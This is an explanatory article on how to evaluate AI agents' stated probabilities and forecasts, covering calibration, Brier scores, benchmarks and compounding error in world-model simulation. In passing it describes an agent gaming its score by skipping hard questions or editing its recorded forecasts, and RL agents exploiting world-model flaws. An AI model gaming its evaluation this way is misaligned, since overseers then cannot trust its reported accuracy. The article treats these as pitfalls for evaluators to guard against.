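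Some philosophers reject the conditions behind these theorems. Michael Huemer, for example, disputes the standard definition of independence. Others accept the theorems but point out that a rule can be useful without being guaranteed to work. The encyclopedia describes simulations by Staffan Angere in which higher coherence usually went with higher probability, for almost every established measure of coherence. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

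Trpin and Justin's simulations suggest when that guide can help. Their simulated scientists learned how likely various events were from repeated observations, and some rejected any evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent. This helped when much of the evidence contained random errors, but it led them further from the truth when the evidence was systematically biased or mostly accurate. Real physicists were misled in a similar way after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge in 1913. His result was slightly off because he used the wrong viscosity for air, and later physicists often got better results but discounted them for disagreeing with his.

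An AI model's errors are often systematic, as the preference against option D shows. That is a reason to be careful with a research agent that discards results because they don't fit.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

Logical checks are most attractive for forecasts, because the outcome may be years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether they predict accuracy. They used ten rules of probability, including these:

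- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.
- **Conditional:** the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability of both.

They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. At most one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps at least 20 cents. The real measure uses a more complicated market, but the idea is the same.

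They then compared these violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions made from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
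| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A different measure of violations gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this is because better models do better at both tasks. But error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks were somewhat more informative than a general measure of ability.

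The study covered a small set of models from 2024, and it compared whole forecasters. A high correlation can help an evaluator choose which forecaster to trust, but it doesn't show which of that forecaster's predictions are right.

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass several of their consistency checks by answering 50% to everything. Applying their ten formulas shows that it would pass seven. The three it would fail include the conditional check, and on the news questions those three had the strongest correlations with accuracy in the betting measure. That pattern may be partly luck because there were so few forecasters, but it makes sense to prefer checks that an uninformative answer can't pass.

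Researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's probability forecasts to remove violations of particular consistency rules. The adjusted forecasts violated those rules less, but they did not reliably improve on the other rules or on accuracy. If a developer trains a model to pass consistency checks, passing them may therefore no longer be good evidence of accuracy.

Even so, these checks can find faults in forecasts long before the outcomes are known. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve in or before 2028.

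The same approach works for claims that can never be checked against an outcome. The water company's agent said that an earlier switch to grease B would have kept the eastern station open during the 2022 flood. In a separate session, an evaluator could ask the agent what shut the station. If it answers that the flood cut the power, the two claims conflict, because better grease would not have restored the electricity.

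### Confidence after exploring alternatives

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model how sure it is. Podolak and Verma found that a model's stated confidence is much more useful if the model has considered alternatives first. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to a DeepSeek R1 model with 32 billion parameters and varied how much it wrote before answering.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.56 without written reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of it. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed the share of right answers but raised the score from 0.66 to 0.84, so the model's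 stated confidence became a better indicator of which facts it lacked.

Semantic entropy over ten short answers scored 0.88, while 200 tokens of reasoning, roughly the same amount of text, scored 0.72. But 55% of answers were right with the reasoning, compared with 37% of the short answers.

In another test, a different model read only DeepSeek's reasoning and estimated which answer it would give. The second model's uncertainty identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (0.84 versus 0.85). Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of confidence and must explore possible answers to estimate its uncertainty. That conclusion is too strong for a study of one model, especially since DeepSeek's confidence on factual questions was better than chance even without reasoning. But much of the useful signal seems to come from the alternatives in the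 text. If the model never considers the right answer, its confidence may stay high. Even with the extra reasoning, DeepSeek's stated confidence in its wrong answers averaged about 80%.

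## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

One false claim stated with 90% confidence may be bad luck, but over many claims an evaluator can compare the stated probabilities with how often the claims were true. Unlike the consistency checks, this comparison needs real outcomes, and the evaluator has to prepare for it before those outcomes are known.

### Recording the forecasts

Suppose the water company wants to know how far to trust its agent's probabilities. The forecast of fewer than 20 failures in 2027 will give it only one outcome to check. The company would learn more by asking the agent how likely each of its 400 pumps is to fail by the end of June.

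Anyone scoring an agent's predictions of pump failures should first decide which pumps to include and what counts as a failure, such as a mechanic replacing a bearing. They should also decide how to treat missing answers, because an agent that is allowed to skip pumps can improve its average score by leaving out the hard ones. They should then save the agent's probabilities in a file the agent can't edit before the first pump fails.

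The agent must not have seen the answers either. This is easy to guarantee for events that haven't happened yet, but waiting is slow, so researchers often test models on past events while hiding everything published afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such backtests are error-prone and that many papers using them report problems with leaked information. Leaks can come from the training data, a web page updated after the event, or the question itself. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report that more than 40% of the questions selected by one earlier project contained the answer before its researchers edited them.

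When the outcomes arrive, the company scores the probabilities and compares the score with that of a base-rate forecaster, whose probability for every claim is the share of all such claims that are true. If 10% of pumps fail in a typical half-year, someone who says 10% for every pump may be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular pump. If the agent can't beat this forecaster's score, its probabilities are of little use as they stand. If the agent also had access to a better forecast, such as a market price, it should have to beat that too.

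### The Brier score and its parts

For N claims with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for true, 0 for false), the formula for the Brier score is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose an agent assigns 90% confidence to each of ten claims, and six are true. Each true claim has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one has a squared error of (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The score is the average, (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.33. An agent that assigned 60% to every claim would have scored 0.24, a lower and therefore better score.

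In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. The evaluator groups the claims by stated probability and calculates

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ wₖ(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ wₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)²
- Uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

In this formula, wₖ is the share of claims in group k, p̄ₖ is their average stated probability, ȳₖ is the share of them that are true, and ȳ is the share of all claims that are true. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in how often their claims are true. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. The agent's ten claims form a single group, so resolution is 0. Reliability is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

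*Expected calibration error* (ECE) uses the same groups but averages the absolute gap between probability and frequency, Σ wₖ|p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a true claim is given a higher probability than a false one, with ties counting half. It is the discrimination score that Podolak and Verma used on DeepSeek's confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

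Here are four ways to forecast the same ten claims. In the last two rows, the forecaster splits the claims into a more likely group of five, four of which are true, and a less likely group of five, two of which are true.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
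| 80% for the likelier five, 40% for the rest | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 40% for the likelier five, 10% for the rest | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between the claims. The fourth row ranks the claims as well as the third does but scores almost as badly as the first, because its probabilities are far too low. Anyone who knew how far off they were could correct them.

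Squaring the error rewards people for reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes a claim has probability q but reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. Scoring by the plain distance |p − y| would reward exaggeration, since a person who believed 70% would expect the best score from saying 100%.

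### How many outcomes it takes

Ten outcomes are enough to show that the agent in the example is overconfident. If its 90% claims were true 90% of the time, it would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1% of the time. But ten outcomes are too few to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%, because an agent whose claims are each true with probability 80% would still get nine or ten right 38% of the time.

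If an agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims, the evaluator could call it overconfident when 16 or more turn out false. The evaluator would then wrongly call an agent with a true accuracy of 90% overconfident about 4% of the time, and miss an agent with a true accuracy of 80% about 13% of the time. With 70 claims and a threshold of 12 or more false, those error rates are 4% and 23%. Telling 90% from 80% therefore takes roughly 70 to 100 outcomes, and telling 90% from 85% takes nearly four times as many.

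All of these outcomes must come from claims with a stated confidence near 90%. A Kosmos report contains 75 to 100 claims, so one report would rarely have enough of these even if every claim had a probability attached. The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent. If twenty claims depend on the same faulty dataset, they may all fail together, and the evaluator has learned about only one mistake.

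### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Its 405 tasks come from studies published after March 2025. Each task describes an experiment's set-up, and the answer is a prediction of the result, given as a multiple-choice selection, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20%.

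The models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers. Some answers may still have leaked into training data despite the date limit, because *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) estimates that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, runs to July 2025. But leaked answers would have raised accuracy, which was low.

The models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more useful.

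A laboratory could therefore act on some of the experts' predictions and ignore the rest, though there can't have been many worth acting on. If experts averaged 20% and no group of answers fell below 5%, at most a fifth of their answers were in the 80% group. The experts' ratings also identified questions on which the models did better, so a laboratory might ask an expert which of a model's predictions to trust.

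Background knowledge written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average but changed their confidence little. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered their accuracy. Adding text to the reasoning trace doesn't help if the added facts are wrong or irrelevant.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, the ratings can show whether a model distinguishes good predictions from bad ones, but not whether predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time.

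### Judging hypotheses from earlier results

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked newer models for probabilities. Most of the team work at Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes. Each gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment the model hasn't seen.

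The hypotheses come from three domains: the effects of drugs on genes, the effects of switching genes off in cancer cells, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half of the hypotheses in each domain are true, so saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
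| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability directly | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.82 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol resemble the last forecaster in the earlier table. They ranked the hypotheses usefully, but their probabilities were so inaccurate that both scored worse than assigning 50% to every hypothesis would have. Mostly, they gave true hypotheses probabilities that were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence.

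A simple correction recovered much of the loss. The team used half of the outcomes in a domain to fit two numbers that shift and stretch a model's log-odds, then applied them to the other half. Claude Opus 5's score fell to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.206, while their rankings barely changed. But the method needs known outcomes from the same domain, so it can't help with a new kind of experiment.

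The low probabilities may have been partly sensible. Only about one result in ten is positive in the original data on drugs and switched-off genes, but the team chose hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that assumed the natural rate would give probabilities that are too low for this test, though it might do better in a real laboratory. Assumptions about base rates are probably only part of the explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly and made their rankings worse.

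### How far one result should move a probability

Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's mind. They used the *weight of evidence*, which compares the odds p / (1 − p) before and after:

w = 10 log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Decibans measure changes in confidence. Moving from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a gain of about 6 decibans. If that move is the right size, hypotheses that have just gained 6 decibans should have four times the odds of being true as hypotheses that started at the same probability and hardly moved.

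To test this, the team sorted each model's updates by size, calculated the actual difference in odds for each group, and fitted a line through the results. Its slope, β, is 1 if the updates are the right size on average, and less than 1 if the model overreacts. With a slope of 0.5, a move from 50% to 80% should have stopped at 67%.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 answering without written reasoning. When it moved from 50% to 80%, it should have moved only to about 55%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89, the slope of the best trained model.

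Random variation exaggerates the problem, because a language model may give a slightly different probability each time, and that difference is counted in the calculation as a response to evidence. But the classifier version of Ibis0 has no such randomness, and its slope was still only 0.41, even though it had the best Brier score. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respond sensibly to its next result.

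A model can overreact to individual results and still give probabilities that are too low on average. It might, for example, start at 15%, fall to 5% after an unfavourable result and rise to 30% after a favourable one. Large moves can also cancel out. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of 1.4 decibans, which is only enough to get from 50% to 58%.

### What training on outcomes repaired

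Ibis0 is Qwen3 trained further on the outcomes in EDB-Bio. In two of its three versions, the reward for each answer was 1 − (p − y)², or one minus its Brier score. The version that states a probability without written reasoning improved its Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193. Its calibration error fell almost to zero, its ranking improved, and its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89.

To see how much of this would carry over, the team trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third.

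| Domain left out | Brier score before training | After training on the other two | After training on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs and genes | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Switching genes off | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

On a domain left out of their training, the classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in reliability but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. They had learned roughly how large their probabilities should be, but were no better at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three domains, they still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

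Even the gain in reliability may not hold in other domains. All three domains in the study had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, which Igoe and colleagues say may explain why calibration transferred. Training may have taught the classifiers to give probabilities that average about 50%, which would make them poorly calibrated in a domain where only 10% of hypotheses are true.

Within familiar domains, calibrated probabilities can help choose the next experiment. The team used Ibis0 to calculate which experiment would most reduce Ibis0's uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with at most 0.062 for models that picked an experiment when asked. This comparison favours Ibis0 because the team measured uncertainty by Ibis0's own beliefs. When judged by the probability Ibis0 assigned to the right answer, the method was only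 slightly better than letting Claude Opus 5 choose the experiment.

### Forecasts of real events

Models do better on public events. Wang and colleagues gave agents 287 questions about politics, business, sport and other subjects, all as of 1 July 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score, about 0.173, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.181. (Both are converted from an index on which answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.) Their calibration differed much more, with an ECE of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. This difference, which the Brier scores barely show, is a reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra for anyone who uses the probabilities to weigh possible gains and losses.

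Leaks probably explain little of this. An AI reviewer that saw neither the question nor the answer screened the agents' live web searches and withheld 16% of the pages. The agents also had an archive containing only pages saved before July, and that archive alone produced about four fifths of the benefit of searching.

On about a quarter of the questions, the models' average score was worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have earned, with or without research. Some of the agents' records show why. Several agents trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. Others applied a reliable fact about one case, such as one coin's production schedule, to a different case.

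A constant 50% forecast can also be too easy a baseline. Li and colleagues scored older Claude models, without search, on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a contract serves as a probability. On questions resolved after June 2025, the four models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, about a quarter better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. But the outcomes were lopsided, so a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.216. The models improved on that by only 11% to 15%.

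Comparing forecasts with market prices is a stricter test. On the 54 questions that Wang and colleagues could match to Polymarket, six of the eight agents scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the 100-point index. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on all 104 matches, and none beat the betting market's Brier score. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so consulting all four would have added little.

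Some AI systems score close to the best human forecasters, but the comparison is disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, a method it warns becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed.

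*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues that a high score on some ForecastBench questions is poor evidence of independent judgement, because the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received, and none had reliably beaten it. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that merely copied the price would therefore have looked excellent.

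*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids relying on an old human baseline by comparing ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots in a new contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to show that they were better forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points. In the new contest, a team of all 274 bots still trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the close result applies to the best systems and not to AI forecasters in general.

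The contrast with SciPredict and EDB-Bio probably has a lot to do with the available evidence. Before an election or an interest-rate decision, an agent can read polls, official statements and other people's forecasts. There may be no published evidence as directly relevant to a new experiment.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model that can't answer a factual question can say so or guess. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models guess. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts from it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. If a model answers only in those cases, each answer implies a probability above 50% that it is right.

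Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed on the questions it could not answer correctly. In September 2026, the firm reported that Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy of any model, 67%, and a score of 43. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on roughly seven in ten of those it could not answer correctly.

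A low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. The lowest rate that month, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. (The firm has since removed the easiest questions, so those figures aren't comparable with later ones.)

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, while another answers 39 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and both leave the rest unanswered. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives them almost the same score, 36 and 37. But 71% of the first model's answers are right, compared with 95% of the second's. The first model may suit someone who will check every answer anyway, while the second may be better for someone who can't check them.

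### Why the studies disagree about overconfidence

The models in SciPredict often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, while those in EDB-Bio appeared underconfident. The results differ partly because the two studies asked about different things.

SciPredict asked how confident a model was in its own chosen answer. Most such answers to hard questions are wrong, so high confidence is usually overconfidence. EDB-Bio supplied the hypothesis and asked whether it was true. If a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% chance of being true, and 40% of them are true, it is underconfident in EDB-Bio's terms because its probabilities are too low. But it is also 90% sure that each hypothesis is false, when only 60% are, which most people would call overconfidence.

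Whether a model is overconfident also depends on how difficult the questions are. A model that always gives 70% confidence is overconfident on questions it gets right 20% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 90% of the time. Results from one set of questions are therefore not enough to justify calling a model overconfident or lowering all its probabilities.

For the same reason, good average calibration can hide large errors. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 chemistry claims and 100 biology claims, and 95 of the chemistry claims and 65 of the biology claims are true. Overall, 80% are true, so its ECE is zero. If it then works only in biology, its probabilities will be 15 points too high. Claude Opus 5's calibration also varied by topic in EDB-Bio. The average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies, using a smoothed measure related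 to ECE, was about 8 points for genetic variants and 33 for drug effects.

After a few hundred outcomes for pumps, the water company could know how often its agent is right about pumps when it states 90% confidence, but not how often it is right about leaking pipes at the same confidence. An evaluator should therefore score each domain separately and collect some outcomes in a new domain before relying on an agent's probabilities there. Until then, it is safer to use the probabilities only to decide which claims to test first, and even that ranking may be poor.

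## How errors grow when a model feeds on its own predictions

The water company can score each forecast of a pump failure separately, but a simulation makes hundreds of predictions in a row, each used as the input to the next. A model that is nearly right at every step may therefore still be badly wrong at the end. Each step in written reasoning also builds on earlier ones, but simulation is easier to study because an engineer can measure how far a predicted state is from the real one.

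Most of the research comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions earn high reward. A model-based agent first learns a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can then simulate several plans and pick the best before acting, or it can train its policy on simulated experience.

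Simulated experience is attractive mainly because it is easier to get than experience in the true environment. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested a model-based method called MBPO on standard robot control tasks. On one task, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the true environment as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

### A bound on compounding error

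Suppose a rollout starts from the correct state, and let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after t steps. The next prediction has two sources of error. It starts from a state that is already wrong by e(t), and even a perfect model would carry that error forward, multiplied by at most some number L. The learned model then adds a new error of at most ε. So

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

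The error is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two, and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After n steps,

e(n) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The right-hand side equals nε if L is 1, and ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. This growth of small one-step errors is called *compounding error*. If ε is 0.01, the bound gives these limits:

| L | Largest error after 20 steps | Largest error after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
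| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | about 1,400 |

L is the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the gap between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. For a cooling cup of coffee, L is below 1, because two cups that start at different temperatures both approach room temperature. The gap between them shrinks, so old errors fade. For the position of a car at a fixed speed, L is 1, because a car that starts a metre ahead stays a metre ahead. For a pencil balanced on its point, L is above 1, because a small difference in tilt soon becomes a large one. When L is 1.1, an early error can double about every seven steps.

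All three rows of the table assume the same one-step accuracy. A one-step test therefore can't show how far ahead a model is reliable.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound that also covers worlds with random outcomes. There, L is the smaller of the model's constant and the real world's. The paper also shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no smaller bound holds for all of them.

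Most rollouts have smaller errors than the bound, because it assumes that every step adds the largest possible error in the worst possible direction. Real errors often partly cancel. If L is 1 and each step adds an error of 0.01, up or down at random, the typical error after 100 steps is about 0.1, a tenth of the limit in the table. The bound can also be too large to be informative, as when the limit is 1,400 but the quantity can only range from 0 to 1.

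But engineers can also easily apply the bound too optimistically, because ε must cover every state the rollout reaches and they usually measure it on real states. After a few steps, the model may produce a state that could never occur, which *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls a "fake" input. The model was trained on real states, so its next error after such an input may be far larger than ε.

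Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example from a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides from side to side. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so when a bullseye is in the middle, the model can't predict which way it will move. It can predict everything else perfectly. The model with the lowest possible one-step error gets a few pixels wrong, producing an image the game would never show. That image becomes its next input, and it makes worse mistakes. After a few more steps it usually predicts that whole targets have vanished, so it is almost useless for planning.

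A second model makes the same mistakes on real images but still gives sensible predictions when its input is an impossible image, so the targets stay in the images it predicts. In 2014 Talvitie had proposed training such a model by running it alongside the game and teaching it to predict the game's next image even when its own last prediction was wrong.

Errors also add up over a plan. If the error in each step's predicted reward grows in proportion to how far into the plan the step comes, the error in the total reward grows with roughly the square of the plan's length, so a plan five times as long has about 25 times the error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this "horizon-squared" growth as a major issue in model learning.

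### When a planner picks the model's mistakes

Compounding error can ruin a rollout regardless of how the actions are chosen. A different problem arises when a planner chooses actions because the model predicts good results from them.

Suppose a planner simulates ten plans, each of which would earn 100 points, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The model's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of ten such errors is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen plan will appear to be worth about 115 points but will earn 100. If the planner compares 1,000 such plans, the largest error will be about 3.2 standard deviations, and the chosen plan will appear to be worth about 132 points. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but comparing more plans makes it likely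 that the chosen one is overestimated by more.

Using the model to choose a plan can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten plans will look about 22 points better than average but will actually be about 11 points better.

Training a policy can involve a much larger search, and some of a learned model's errors are large or systematic. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, trained a world model on the recordings, and trained the agent entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs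 disappear as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

They then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and trained an agent at each setting.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

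Random actions scored 210 in the real game. Anyone who chose among these agents by their scores in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the real game.

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent could get a nearly perfect score without skill, so this result is not quite a case of exploitation. At higher temperatures the monsters did fire, and the added randomness made it harder for the agent to rely on tricks. But too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed 100 real games per agent to find the best temperature.

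### Starting again from real states

MBPO limits both problems by keeping rollouts short. It picks a state from the agent's real experience, simulates a few steps from there, and starts again from another real state. Janner and colleagues call this a *branched rollout*. Each restart sets the error back to zero, and the policy has only a few steps to reach states where the model is wrong.

The guarantee they first derived was strongest for rollouts of zero steps, which means not using the model at all, because it assumed that the model's accuracy would fall sharply whenever the policy changed. When they measured this, they found that models trained on more data lost less accuracy under new policies. A revised guarantee based on such measurements was strongest for short rollouts, provided the model was accurate enough.

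On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit, but the best schedule lengthened them from 1 to 15 steps during training. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The policy did not seem to be exploiting the model, since its rewards in the model and in the true environment were highly correlated. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate how well the policy would do.

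Results like these made short rollouts standard practice. But a short rollout is not always the safer choice, and two later studies show why.

### Fixed actions and policies that react

Asadi and colleagues proved their bound for a fixed sequence of actions. An agent that follows such a sequence has what Talvitie calls a *blind* policy, one that depends only on the actions taken so far. Most useful policies instead choose each action based on the current state.

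This difference matters a lot in cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) trained world models on 20,000 steps of random actions. The pole fell after 22 steps on average, so the data contained little sustained balancing. They saved versions at several stages of training to compare good models with poor ones.

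When the sequence of actions was fixed, even the best model drifted from the true path within hundreds of steps. When a policy chose each action from the simulated state, every model stayed close to the true path except one trained on a single pass through the data. Even a model with much larger one-step errors than the best model deviated only slightly.

The bound helps explain this result. A falling pole has an L above 1, so a small error in its tilt grows. But a good policy pushes the pole back towards upright, which brings two slightly different tilts closer together. Near upright, the pole and the policy together can therefore have an L below 1.

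Wissmann and colleagues then used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the policy's value, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting for less. The highest possible value was about 100, and the estimates had a typical error (root mean square) of 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a standard model-free method. That method also relies on its own predictions, because it learns each state's value from the reward received and its own estimate of the next state's value.

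This is one small benchmark, and the task favours the result because balancing means repeatedly returning to the same position. In other tasks, reacting can make an error larger. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left if it is slightly left of centre and on the right otherwise. A tiny error in its simulated position could then send it round the wrong side.

The policy in these rollouts also reacts only to simulated states, so a rollout can be stable without tracking the real system. If the model leaves out friction in the cart's wheels, for example, the simulated pole may stay up for 1,000 steps while the real one falls.

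### Why longer rollouts can reduce overestimation

The second study concerns *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Most methods penalise the agent for unfamiliar actions or keep rollouts short, and many do both. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUBAY, a method that does neither and often simulates hundreds of steps.

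If an agent stops a rollout early, it still has to estimate everything that would have happened afterwards. It does this by adding a value for the last simulated state:

value of an action = discounted rewards over H simulated steps + γᴴ × estimated value of the state after H steps

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The estimated value at the end is often too high, for the same reason that the winner of the ten plans looked too good. The agent prefers actions whose values it has overestimated, and in offline learning it gets no new experience to correct these overestimates.

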